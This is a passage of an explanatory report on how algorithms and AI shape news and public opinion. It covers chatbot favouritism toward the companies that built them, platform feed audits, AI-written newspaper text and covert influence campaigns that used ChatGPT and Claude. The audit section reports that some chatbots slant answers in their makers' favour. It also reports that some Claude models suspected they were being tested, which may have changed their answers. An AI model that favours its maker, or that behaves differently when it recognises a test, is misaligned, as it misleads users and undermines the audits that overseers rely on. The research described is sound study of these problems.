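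A company has a more obvious interest in what its chatbot tells people about the company itself. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. Their 25 prompts asked, for example, whether the story was correct, how it reflected on the company and whether the user should do anything differently. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it.

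Simply comparing how kind a model is to its own maker and to rivals would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals. The stories about xAI, for instance, were on average far more damaging than those about Anthropic. Finke and Casper therefore fitted the equation

favourability = average + model + story + grader + prompt + partiality

Each middle term accounts for one innocent explanation: some models are more favourable to everyone, some stories are worse, some graders score more generously, and some prompts invite harsher answers. *Partiality* is the extra favour that remains when a company's models discuss stories about that company. It would be 1 if the models' answers were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

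| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The figure for xAI equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point grading scale, and the figure for OpenAI less than 0.15. A reader could not detect either bias from a single answer. It shows up only across thousands of answers, when models from other companies judge the same stories more harshly. One of the most lopsided examples concerned a report that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3's answer was that the user should change nothing, and it counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour, which is an opinion someone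 might honestly hold.

For Google, Meta and Alibaba, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a figure close to xAI's, so chatbots don't inevitably favour their makers. But the audit can't show whether the other four companies intended this behaviour, caused it by accident or trained models that developed it on their own.

At each of those four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This could be real progress, or newer models could be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two of Anthropic's Claude models wrote that they suspected a test, typically because the story was more recent than their training data and looked invented. That suspicion could also raise the score, since a model that assumes bad news about Anthropic is fabricated will defend the company. Finke and Casper suggest building future audits from real users' questions, which would be harder to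 recognise as tests.

### Twitter's audit of its own feed

A feed has a more natural baseline than a search engine, because the same posts can appear in chronological order. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a team that included Twitter employees, used this group to measure *amplification*, meaning how much more often the ranking system shows something than the baseline does:

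amplification = (share of algorithmic-feed users who saw it ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw it − 1) × 100%

From April to August 2020, researchers tracked tweets from 3,634 accounts of elected legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Amplification of 0% means the algorithm left a party's reach unchanged, and 100% means it doubled it. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to what many people expected.

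When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, however, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true. For example, two parties might have two politicians each, and every politician might reach 100 people in the chronological feed, with no overlap between audiences. The algorithm then doubles each politician's audience to 200. In the first party, the two politicians gain different new readers, none of whom had seen either politician before, so the party's total reach rises from 200 to 400. In the second party, each politician's new readers are the other's old ones, so the total stays at 200. Amplification is 100% for every politician and for the first party, but zero for the second party.

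The figure for individual politicians is the better test of whether the software treats them fairly, while the figure for parties is closer to what matters for public opinion. Twitter could have truthfully reported either one as its political slant.

For news articles, the results also depended on who had rated the outlets. The researchers used ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, which mostly agree about right-leaning outlets but place many left-leaning ones differently. By AllSides' ratings, the algorithm amplified the most partisan outlets on both sides more than those in the centre, and the right slightly more than the left. By Ad Fontes' ratings, it amplified the most left-wing outlets noticeably less than most other groups.

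As in the Meta experiments, the algorithm indirectly affected what people on the chronological feed saw, so its true effect was probably larger than these figures.

### What users say they want

A company can defend its feed by arguing that the algorithm only gives people what they like. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested this claim with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. People then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

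The political tweets selected by the algorithm were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less. Selecting tweets by predicted clicks and replies can therefore promote political content that users don't prefer.

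The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person had said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side, but it contained roughly as much hostility towards opponents as before. So a feed that matches people's stated wishes isn't a neutral baseline either, and a company that adopted it could show people a more one-sided picture of politics.

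This audit comes closer than most to measuring an effect on people, because participants reported how each tweet made them feel. But a feeling right after reading a tweet may not last. In the Meta experiments, three months on a chronological feed had no detectable effect on such attitudes.

### Test accounts on X and TikTok in 2024

Outside researchers used to study Twitter more than other platforms because it let their software request large amounts of data. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that this access has since ended. Many auditors now rely on *sock puppets*, accounts they control.

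In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 such accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US election and collected more than nine million tweets. The accounts were left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced or neutral, and the study focused on posts from people they didn't follow. A chronological feed, the usual baseline, doesn't include such posts, so it can't be used for comparison. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more from their own side and less from the other. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, right-leaning accounts gained the most from this kind of exposure.

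TikTok is even harder to audit because almost everything people watch there is recommended. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) used mirror-image accounts as their baseline in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Every week from April to November 2024, they created 21 new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of these accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. After technical failures, 323 runs remained.

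On TikTok, the Republican accounts got about 11.8% more videos favouring their own party than the Democratic accounts did, and the Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos favouring the opposing party. Democratic accounts received 27% of TikTok's recommendations of videos from Donald Trump's channel, while Republican accounts received only 15% of its recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking Democrats rather than videos praising Republicans.

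Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain TikTok's Republican skew by simulating 48 simpler feeds that chose videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, followers and similar counts. None produced a Republican skew as large as TikTok's, and most leaned towards the Democrats. This is a strong check, but it leaves out viewing time, which outsiders can't see and which TikTok's algorithm reportedly tried to predict as early as 2021. If attacks on Democrats kept people watching for longer, even without more likes, a feed with no political aim could have promoted them. Only about 23% of the videos had transcripts that the researchers could classify, although a sample of the others looked similar.

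The audit method doesn't seem to produce right-leaning results by itself. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team's earlier audit of YouTube had found a left-leaning bias in the United States (*TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds*). *Nature* has since published the TikTok paper as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

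Ibrahim and colleagues point out that young voters, many of whom get news from TikTok, moved ten points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024. Their audit used automated accounts rather than real voters, so it doesn't show that TikTok caused any of that shift.

### AI agents as auditors

Most sock puppets only follow accounts, watch a fixed list of videos or like posts according to a simple rule, so a feed that adapts to its user may treat them differently from people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used AI agents instead. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home city, education and political outlook drawn from US survey data, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on.

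The 1,120 agents browsed X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on election day. Each one used both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, so every account served as its own baseline.

| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Amplification by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (could be chance) |
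| Setting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% |

The absolute increases are smaller than these percentages may suggest, with toxic posts rising from about 4 to 5.4 in every hundred and right-leaning posts from 15 to 18. The relative rise in right-leaning posts is fairly close to the 17% rise in conservative posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded among real X users in 2023, which suggests that the agents are a reasonable substitute for people, at least for this purpose.

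The averages hide large differences between users. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts by more than 20% for left-leaning and right-leaning agents alike. It cut left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning agents but made no clear difference to them for left-leaning ones. Toxic posts rose by 80% for left-leaning agents and didn't change detectably for the others. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that X was only giving people more of what they agreed with, because left-leaning agents should then have seen more left-leaning posts.

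Researchers using agents can also change one fact about a user and keep everything else the same. Morosini and colleagues gave some copies of each persona a different apparent age, gender or location while GPT-4o kept behaving as the original character. On average, none of these changes had a reliable effect. For particular personas, 26 of the 252 effects they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. X may therefore respond to a user's apparent age or gender differently for different kinds of people, with the effects cancelling out on average.

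The accounts were all new, and GPT-4o's imitation of a conservative pensioner on X may be a caricature, which would affect what the algorithm learned to show. The agents also had to avoid detection, so the researchers added human-like pauses and matched each account's internet address to its supposed home. TikTok improved its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended Ibrahim and colleagues' audit before they could see whether the skew outlasted the election. A platform that can recognise an auditor's accounts could also leave them running and show them a more balanced feed than other users get.

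## How automation and editors shape news coverage

Search engines and feeds can only rank what somebody has published, and editors have always decided what to publish. Editors' influence on public opinion is hard to measure because outlets write about what their readers already care about. If coverage of immigration and public concern about it rise together, either could have caused the other.

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded 33 American outlets, most of them small, to cover topics at randomly chosen times. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets agreed to write about one policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for publication. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

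On average, about three extra articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts on the policy area over the following week, an increase of about 10% compared with a whole week's posts. The paper's headline figure of 62.7% compares the week's extra posts with the total for a single ordinary day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally, and the effect had faded by the sixth day.

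This comes close to measuring *agenda-setting*, or influence over which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them. But the researchers counted posts, and someone who already cared about immigration may have just found a reason to mention it. They also mostly chose quiet weeks, when a few articles had less competition. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) later reported four experiments with one major outlet and concluded that the outlet's influence was limited.

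As far as King and colleagues know, no reader reported anything odd about the articles to the outlets. An owner of several newspapers could time their coverage in the same way, and each article would still be ordinary journalism.

### What Fox News did to votes

The best-known evidence on how news coverage affects votes comes from the spread of Fox News, a conservative channel that started in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, so some towns had it by the 2000 election while similar towns nearby did not. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel. Those towns had not been moving to the right before it arrived. Republicans also gained there in Senate races that Fox News hardly covered, which suggests a general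 shift in voters' outlook.

Only about 35% of households could get the channel, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. If those votes all came from the other party, the margin changed by up to 0.4 points. That happens to match a rough estimate, based on Epstein and Robertson's experiment in India, for a biased search engine.

DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated a *persuasion rate*, the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel convinced to vote Republican. The estimate is 3% to 8% if the audience includes everyone who remembered watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% if it includes only people who recorded at least half an hour of continuous viewing in a diary. The second estimate is higher because the same number of extra votes is divided among far fewer viewers.

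An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so the result may be somewhat sensitive to the data and methods. If the result is right, it is evidence against the idea that people discount a slant once they know about it, because Fox News's politics were well known and its effect had not shrunk by 2004.

### Articles written with AI

American newspapers now publish a good deal of AI-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in all.

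Small newspapers used AI much more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. Rates were higher for science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%) than for crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%). Rates also varied by owner, with Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media above 15% and Hearst below 1%.

Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI to readers. They also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one made-up or false claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones.

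The accuracy of these figures depends on the detector, Pangram. It splits a text into segments, estimates the likelihood that AI wrote each one, and combines the scores into a label. A "mixed" label doesn't show whether AI supplied the article's argument or only tidied up a few paragraphs.

Pangram's makers say it wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000, and an independent test of the program found about eight errors in 10,000 texts. When Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the main collection would be false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of flags where AI use is rare. If Pangram flags 0.7% of a newspaper's articles, the same error rate means about one flag in seven could be wrong.

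A rival detector, GPTZero, disagreed with Pangram more often. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classed 108 as human-written. The test on older articles suggests that GPTZero was wrong about most of these, but nobody knows how many AI-written articles Pangram misses. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but the test on older articles doesn't rely on the company's claims. The 9% is probably a fair estimate of the share of articles that contain AI-written text, and if anything it may be too low.

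### Opinion pieces

Weather reports and gadget news are unlikely to change anyone's politics, but opinion pieces might. Russell and colleagues compared opinion pieces and other articles from three national newspapers in the summer of 2025:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | Other articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
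| *The New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

In a larger collection of 44,803 opinion pieces from the same newspapers, the share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI writing. Regular columnists hardly used AI, and the heaviest users were influential guests such as politicians, executives and scientists. More than half of the opinion pieces were about politics and government.

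Editors disagree about whether it matters if contributors write with AI. *AI in journalism*, a running list of mistakes and scandals (Tobitt, 2026), describes two cases from August 2026. The *Financial Times* put a notice on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who had broken its rules by using AI to condense a longer draft. Less than two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* defended an article that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI without disclosing it. Its opinion editor argued that nobody could doubt the article was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

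That is a reasonable answer to the charge of fakery, but doesn't rule out influence. In the autocomplete experiments, people sincerely held the opinions a biased assistant had nudged them towards, and most denied that it had affected them. Röttger and colleagues found that ordinary writers' AI-assisted text came across as more extreme and more confident than they intended, and the same may be true of newspaper columns.

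### Reporters who ask a chatbot

A detector can't find AI's influence on an article if a reporter used a chatbot to research it and then wrote every word. This seems to be common. Cision, a public relations software company, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets in 2026. According to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*, 48% used AI to think up story angles, interview questions and headlines, and 43% used it for research and fact-checking. The share who used no AI tools fell from 33% to 21% in a year. A 2026 Medianet survey found that only 54% of journalists used generative AI, but 45% listed background research among its uses.

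If thousands of reporters ask the same few models what is interesting about a housing bill, they may all get similar suggestions. Bhat and colleagues found that writers took up topics an assistant had raised even when they rejected its wording. Reporters might adopt suggested story angles in the same way, though the study's participants were not journalists at work. A reporter who relies on a search engine for background could also pass on a slant in its results to readers who never use that search engine.

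Factual errors are easier to trace. In April 2026 *The New York Times* published a false quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, called politicians who switch parties "turncoats" and told them to resign that night. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't checked it. The newspaper took more than two weeks to correct the error. Tobitt reports that it replaced the quotation with a genuine remark, that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians. Nobody seems to have intended to make Poilievre sound harsher, but until the correction readers had a false impression of him from a newspaper they had reason to trust.

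AI-generated text can also get past careful reporters. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram classed as human-written, except for a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated. The person quoted had probably used AI to write a press statement.

### The invented freelancer

In 2025 several publications discovered they had published work by a journalist who probably didn't exist. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, traced articles under the name Margaux Blanchard to at least six British and American outlets. The articles included a *Wired* feature on couples who married inside the game Minecraft, two personal essays in *Business Insider* and a piece on journalists in Guatemala for *Index on Censorship*, a magazine about free expression. Most of the articles named and quoted people whom Tobitt could not find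 online.

The scheme failed when Blanchard offered the editor Jacob Furedi a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained with human remains. The town does not exist, and Furedi could find no trace of it. Blanchard replied that the town "doesn't advertise itself" and claimed to have pieced the story together from public records, but ignored a request to see them.

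*Wired* had removed its article months earlier, after Blanchard couldn't supply the details its payment system needed and asked for PayPal or a cheque instead. An editor then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written. The magazine admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the article (Tobitt, *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*). By then other outlets, including Mashable, had followed up the story. Blanchard could also show the next editor a link to each published article.

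Blanchard's motive was probably money, and the articles had no obvious political line. The same method would also work for spreading a political message, and Iranian operators later placed articles under false bylines. Commercial promoters have already tried it. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes four apparently invented freelancers whose articles in *Forbes*, HuffPost and elsewhere promoted particular cryptocurrencies.

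Others pose as experts so that reporters will quote them. Companies selling vapes, essay-writing services and other products seem to have done this to get links from news sites, which help them rise in Google's results. *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* (Waugh, 2025) reports that publishers removed or amended dozens of stories after an investigation. In these cases, Google's ranking system indirectly affected what newspapers printed by making links from them valuable.

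### When readers stop clicking

Traffic also affects coverage in a less dishonest way. Outlets that depend on advertising need visitors, so they have a reason to commission stories that attract them. AI summaries answer readers' questions on Google's own page, which gives readers less reason to visit the outlet's.

In Pew Research Center data from 2025, people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link 8% of the time, half as often as people who didn't see one (Fortune, 2025). But Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions, which people could often answer without clicking a link anyway.

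Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and recorded their searches for two weeks with a browser extension. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got Google's chatbot-like AI Mode, but so many dropped out or evaded it that the results for that group are only suggestive.

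| Type of search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 (could be chance) |

*Figures from the April 2026 draft. Clicks on advertisements are not included.*

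The draft reported a 38% drop in clicks, which Agarwal and Sen have since revised to 39.8%. The last row serves as a check, since the extension changed nothing on those pages, and clicks there hardly differed. Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches, so by the draft's figures they cut clicks across all searches by about 16%. The drop came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Links inside the summaries made up for little of it, accounting for only about 8% of clicks.

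People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, and more than 95% of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. So Google could change how much traffic publishers get without most users noticing.

The experiment counted clicks to every kind of outside site, and most searches for hard news still don't produce an overview. The loss is therefore probably smaller for breaking news than for health advice or background explainers.

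A made-up example shows how this could change coverage. Suppose a newspaper earns $20 per 1,000 visits and spends $300 to report an explainer on water bills. With 20,000 visits from Google, the explainer earns $400, a profit of $100. If an overview appears on every search that leads to the explainer, and visits fall by 39.8%, it earns about $241 and loses $59. A celebrity story that costs the same and gets its 20,000 visits from social media still makes $100. An AI-written explainer that costs $50 would make $191 with the reduced traffic.

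An editor who follows these numbers will commission fewer explainers or have AI write them, and readers will get less original reporting about water bills. This can happen even if nobody at the newspaper or Google has an opinion on the subject. Social media may not make up for the lost visits, since X's algorithm more than halved news organisations' share of the feed.

In February 2026, Press Gazette reported that Clickout Media, an agency specialising in search rankings, had taken over several gaming sites, dismissed staff and filled the sites with AI-written stories about casinos.

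Agarwal and Sen warn that publishers may have less reason to produce good information, but they measured clicks, not what publishers later produced. Google could pay publishers for using their work, but Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get better terms than small ones. In King and colleagues' experiments, a handful of small outlets was enough to increase national discussion of a topic, so losing small outlets could matter more than one would expect from the size of their audiences.

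No study appears to link the use of AI in newsrooms to a measured change in public opinion. Russell and colleagues counted articles, and the surveys asked journalists about their habits. Researchers could adapt King and colleagues' method to test for such a link. Outlets could run stories suggested by AI in randomly chosen weeks and stories chosen by editors in the others, while researchers polled their readers. This would be slow, since the original experiments required nearly five years of negotiation with the outlets.

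## Influence campaigns that used AI

Governments and hired firms have invented writers like Margaux Blanchard for political ends, as part of *influence operations*. These are organised campaigns to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Much of the public evidence on AI's role in them comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both can examine what people type into their chatbots, so they sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. Once the posts and articles appear on other platforms, the companies have to rely on public sources.

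### Early cases and a scale for reach

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published in May 2024, reported a first large batch of cases. OpenAI had banned the accounts of five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Brovko's *Russia used artificial intelligence OpenAI in anti-Ukrainian influence campaigns* lists how they used the company's models. A Russian group that OpenAI named Bad Grammar, for its poor writing, generated code for a Telegram bot and short political comments. Another Russian operation, Doppelganger, generated comments against Ukraine in five languages. The Chinese network Spamouflage used AI to study social media activity and write posts. The Iranian group generated long articles, and the Israeli company, Stoic, invented people for its fake accounts.

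None of the five attracted much attention from real people, and some replied to their own posts to look popular. Some operators also posted messages from OpenAI's models by mistake, which revealed that the rest of their text was machine-written, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. In 2023, the same kind of mistake had led Menczer's group to fox8, a network of more than a thousand Twitter bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams. The bots occasionally posted ChatGPT's refusals to follow instructions.

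Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helped groups running influence campaigns write more and translate better, but did not help with their main problem, distribution (KQED carried the interview). Later cases mostly support this.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate each campaign from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. The descriptions of levels 1 to 4 below draw on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's ratings and a Council on Foreign Relations article.

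| Level | How far the material spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It appeared on several platforms, but few real people picked it up |
| 3 | It appeared on several platforms, with some signs of a real audience |
| 4 | Established news media carried it |
| 5 | Politicians in several countries commented on it, in OpenAI's first case at this level |
| 6 | The top of the scale, which none of the campaigns described here reached |

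None of the five operations of 2024 rated above level 2. The scale measures how far material spreads, regardless of whether anyone believes it, so an official denial can raise a campaign's rating even if every reader had already dismissed the rumour.

A second Iranian operation, in August 2024, published articles on five websites and comments from more than a dozen fake people on X, some of them about the US presidential campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) found no sign that it reached a meaningful audience. A later campaign, which OpenAI named Sponsored Discontent, reached level 4 by getting articles about American failings into widely read Latin American news sites such as Peru's *La República*. OpenAI thinks the operators may have paid for at least some of the space. If so, they got those articles placed by paying, and AI only saved them the cost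 of a writer.

### The research centre in Latin America

Russian operators have also tried to use the authority of research institutes to gain credibility. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the institute published copied research and put real researchers' names on articles they hadn't written. Its website listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of its posts got few views, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of level 3.

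Six weeks later, on 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two more ambitious campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It named the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of an organisation called the Social Research Center. Using Clark's name, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and told them what to work on. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who employed them. Lautman counts more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research.

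Honest staff make a front organisation much harder to expose. Only the centre's stated purpose and funder were false. A journalist who phoned would have reached a real employee, and a plagiarism check on most of the articles would have found nothing.

The campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes several of its forgeries. In Ecuador, the group spread fake audio in which a Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. A TikTok video falsely claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and a fact-checking outlet refuted it. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz.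 The government denied it.

In one hoax, operators posing as education officials emailed schools in Peru and asked them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had done so. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that this spread is why OpenAI, which rated the campaign 5, considered it the widest-reaching it had found.

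AI played a small part in the campaign. The operators generated some fake material, but they mostly used ChatGPT to translate, edit and write reports to their superiors. Other parts of the campaign, such as forging an email to a headteacher and paying staff, didn't require AI. By using ChatGPT for their reports, the operators also revealed the campaign to OpenAI, which was looking for such campaigns. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators were using AI to save themselves work, as many other people do, and that this helped to get them caught.

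OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports and did not tie the campaign to a particular Russian agency. But the operators showed far more interest in Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence network, than in any other Russian organisation.

### Nearly 100 articles by seven invented writers

The Iranian campaign used AI to produce its articles. The operators posed as seven American or other Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI counted roughly a dozen outlets, although Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at 20 or more. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for a client, but couldn't identify either.

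According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, the operators gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission rules, and asked it to edit the draft to fit them. Then they asked it to write an email to the editor. They could repeat this for any outlet that accepts outside contributions.

The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, published a column by "Ervin Hoskins" warning that Americans would be paying for the war long after the fighting stopped. PeaceVoice, a small progressive think tank in Oregon, had sent the column to the newspaper, as it had done with other articles for years. The editor, David Adlerstein, told reporters that he doesn't normally run PeaceVoice columns because his readers lean strongly Republican, but this one seemed thoughtful and did not attack Donald Trump stridently.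 He did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. OpenAI's image checker later identified the author's photograph as AI-generated.

By the time the column reached Florida, it had the benefit of PeaceVoice's reputation as well as its own argument. The editor's judgement also helped the operators slightly, because he would have rejected a crude attack on the president, and a moderate column about the cost of the war is more likely to persuade a Republican reader.

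Some placements needed even less effort. One of the writers appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, which told KJZZ that anyone can post there and that its staff do not review posts beforehand. Middle East Monitor in London published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. It has nearly two million Facebook followers, according to VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*, but the follower count doesn't show how many people read any of the 21 articles.

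Hoskins's supposedly American Instagram account was based in Iran, according to the platform's transparency page, and X's page showed a connection through an app for West Asia (NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* describes the screenshots). An editor could have checked this in a minute or two, but nothing in the writer's column gave cause for suspicion.

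OpenAI rated the articles 4. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in English and Persian. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that these comments typically drew likes, views and replies in the single or double digits, many of them from the campaign's own accounts. Since the same team used the same AI model for both, the articles most likely did better because they appeared in outlets that already had readers, which new accounts lack.

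The Florida column could be covert influence without containing a false statement, because readers would have judged it differently if they had known it came from Iran. But many real American writers were making the same argument at the time, so the column probably added little. King and colleagues increased discussion of a topic by having a few outlets cover it in the same week. The Iranian operators averaged only six or seven articles a month worldwide, on a war that news organisations everywhere were already covering.

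### One story in several places

In September 2026 Anthropic published nine cases in which influence operations had used its Claude models. The table lists eight of them.

| Who ran it | What Claude did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts for a radio station, and staff contracts demanding loyalty to Russia | 4 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Drew up campaign plans and fake personas, and wrote messages in six languages | 3 |
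| One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-wrote testimony for a United Nations session | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish technology company | Helped to build a system for running about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters | 2 |
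| Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonated a real activist in private chats | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Wrote political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |

The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but most of the articles drew hardly any visible reaction. The radio station in the Central African Republic reached far more people because it was already broadcasting daily on FM.

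The French network seems to have had no political allegiance. It rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests that it worked for whoever paid. On 11 September 2025, its supposedly unrelated sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, revealing their connection.

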